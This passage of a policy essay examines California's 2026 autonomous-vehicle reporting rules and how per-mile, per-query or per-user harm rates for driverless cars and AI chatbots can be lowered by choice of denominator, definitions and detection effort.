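The state dropped disengagement reports in rules it approved on April 28, 2026, because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", in the DMV's words. Commenters had asked for a narrower measure that left out routine takeovers. The new reports are monthly and start 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August if they took effect on approval. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists what companies have to report:

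- **System failures:** a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the car from driving itself reliably.
- **Immobilizations:** a car with no driver stopped in the road and a person had to move it.
- **Hard braking:** the car slowed by at least 3 meters per second, braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
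- **Miles:** the distance each car drove in autonomous mode.

Companies must report a system failure even if a later simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened, so they can't use simulations to shrink the count. The narrower definition gives them another way to shrink it, because the company decides whether its driver was responding to a malfunction or only being careful. The DMV can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure, but only if it knows about the failure.

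Companies must give the coordinates of each system failure to within about 11 meters, but they report their miles only by car and permit type, not by road. A rate of failures per mile calculated from these reports will therefore still reward highway driving.

The braking rule has a notch at its reporting threshold, so a company could program its cars to brake just below it with little effect on stopping distance. A car going 35 miles per hour needs 24.5 meters to stop at the threshold and about half a meter more at 4.9 meters per second squared, a difference that would rarely matter. The greater risk is a car that delays braking hard when it should, since the rule counts a necessary emergency stop the same as a needless one. Companies have to report what triggered each event, which should help officials distinguish necessary stops from needless ones.

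California also uses test miles as a threshold. A company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer a commercial service with light vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a detailed argument that its vehicles are safe, which limits what it can gain from easy miles alone.

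Lin and colleagues point to a better per-mile measure in a study by Kusano and others, which compared crash rates over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Crashes are harder than takeovers to exclude by narrowing the definition. The comparison still depends on a benchmark that covers the same kinds of roads and conditions, and Waymo, which has an interest in the result, supplied the mileage data. Deaths are so rare that showing a difference in them would take hundreds of millions of miles.

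### Harm per user or per query

Lin and colleagues argue that the same problems apply to other AI systems, since a model with more users has more chances to fail. Developers that report a harm rate and regulators that limit one have to choose what to divide the harms by.

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and 10,000 of the answers are harmful, or 10 per million. The developer then also puts the model on a search page, where it answers 4 billion simple questions a day with one harmful answer per million. The combined rate falls to 2.8 per million, while harmful answers rise to 14,000 a day. The easy queries lower the rate in the same way that highway miles lower a driverless car's failure rate. The developer may have added them for ordinary business reasons, but a limit on the rate would give it another reason to do so.

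"Query" is also harder to define than "mile". An AI agent working on one request may call the model 200 times. If one request in 10,000 ends in harm, the rate is 100 per million requests but only 0.5 per million calls. Dividing by users avoids this problem but treats someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who talks to the chatbot for hours a day. A developer with twice as many monthly users as weekly users can also halve its rate for a given week by dividing by monthly users.

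The number of harms a developer counts depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose its automated filter catches 80% of harmful answers, and it switches to a cheaper filter that catches 50%. If the true rate stays at 10 per million, the reported rate will fall from 8 to 5. Telling test drivers to wait longer before taking control lowers the reported failure rate of driverless cars in a similar way. Some business customers also forbid developers to review their data. If those customers send 40% of the queries and the developer includes those queries in the denominator, its reported rate will be 40% lower than the rate in the traffic it can see.

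A large AI service handles enough queries for its developer to measure even rare events, while driverless cars will take years to drive enough miles for that. But a crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas a person who acts on a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the harm to the answer, and the developer may never hear of it. Developers can count answers that look harmful, but this is closer to counting disengagements than crashes.
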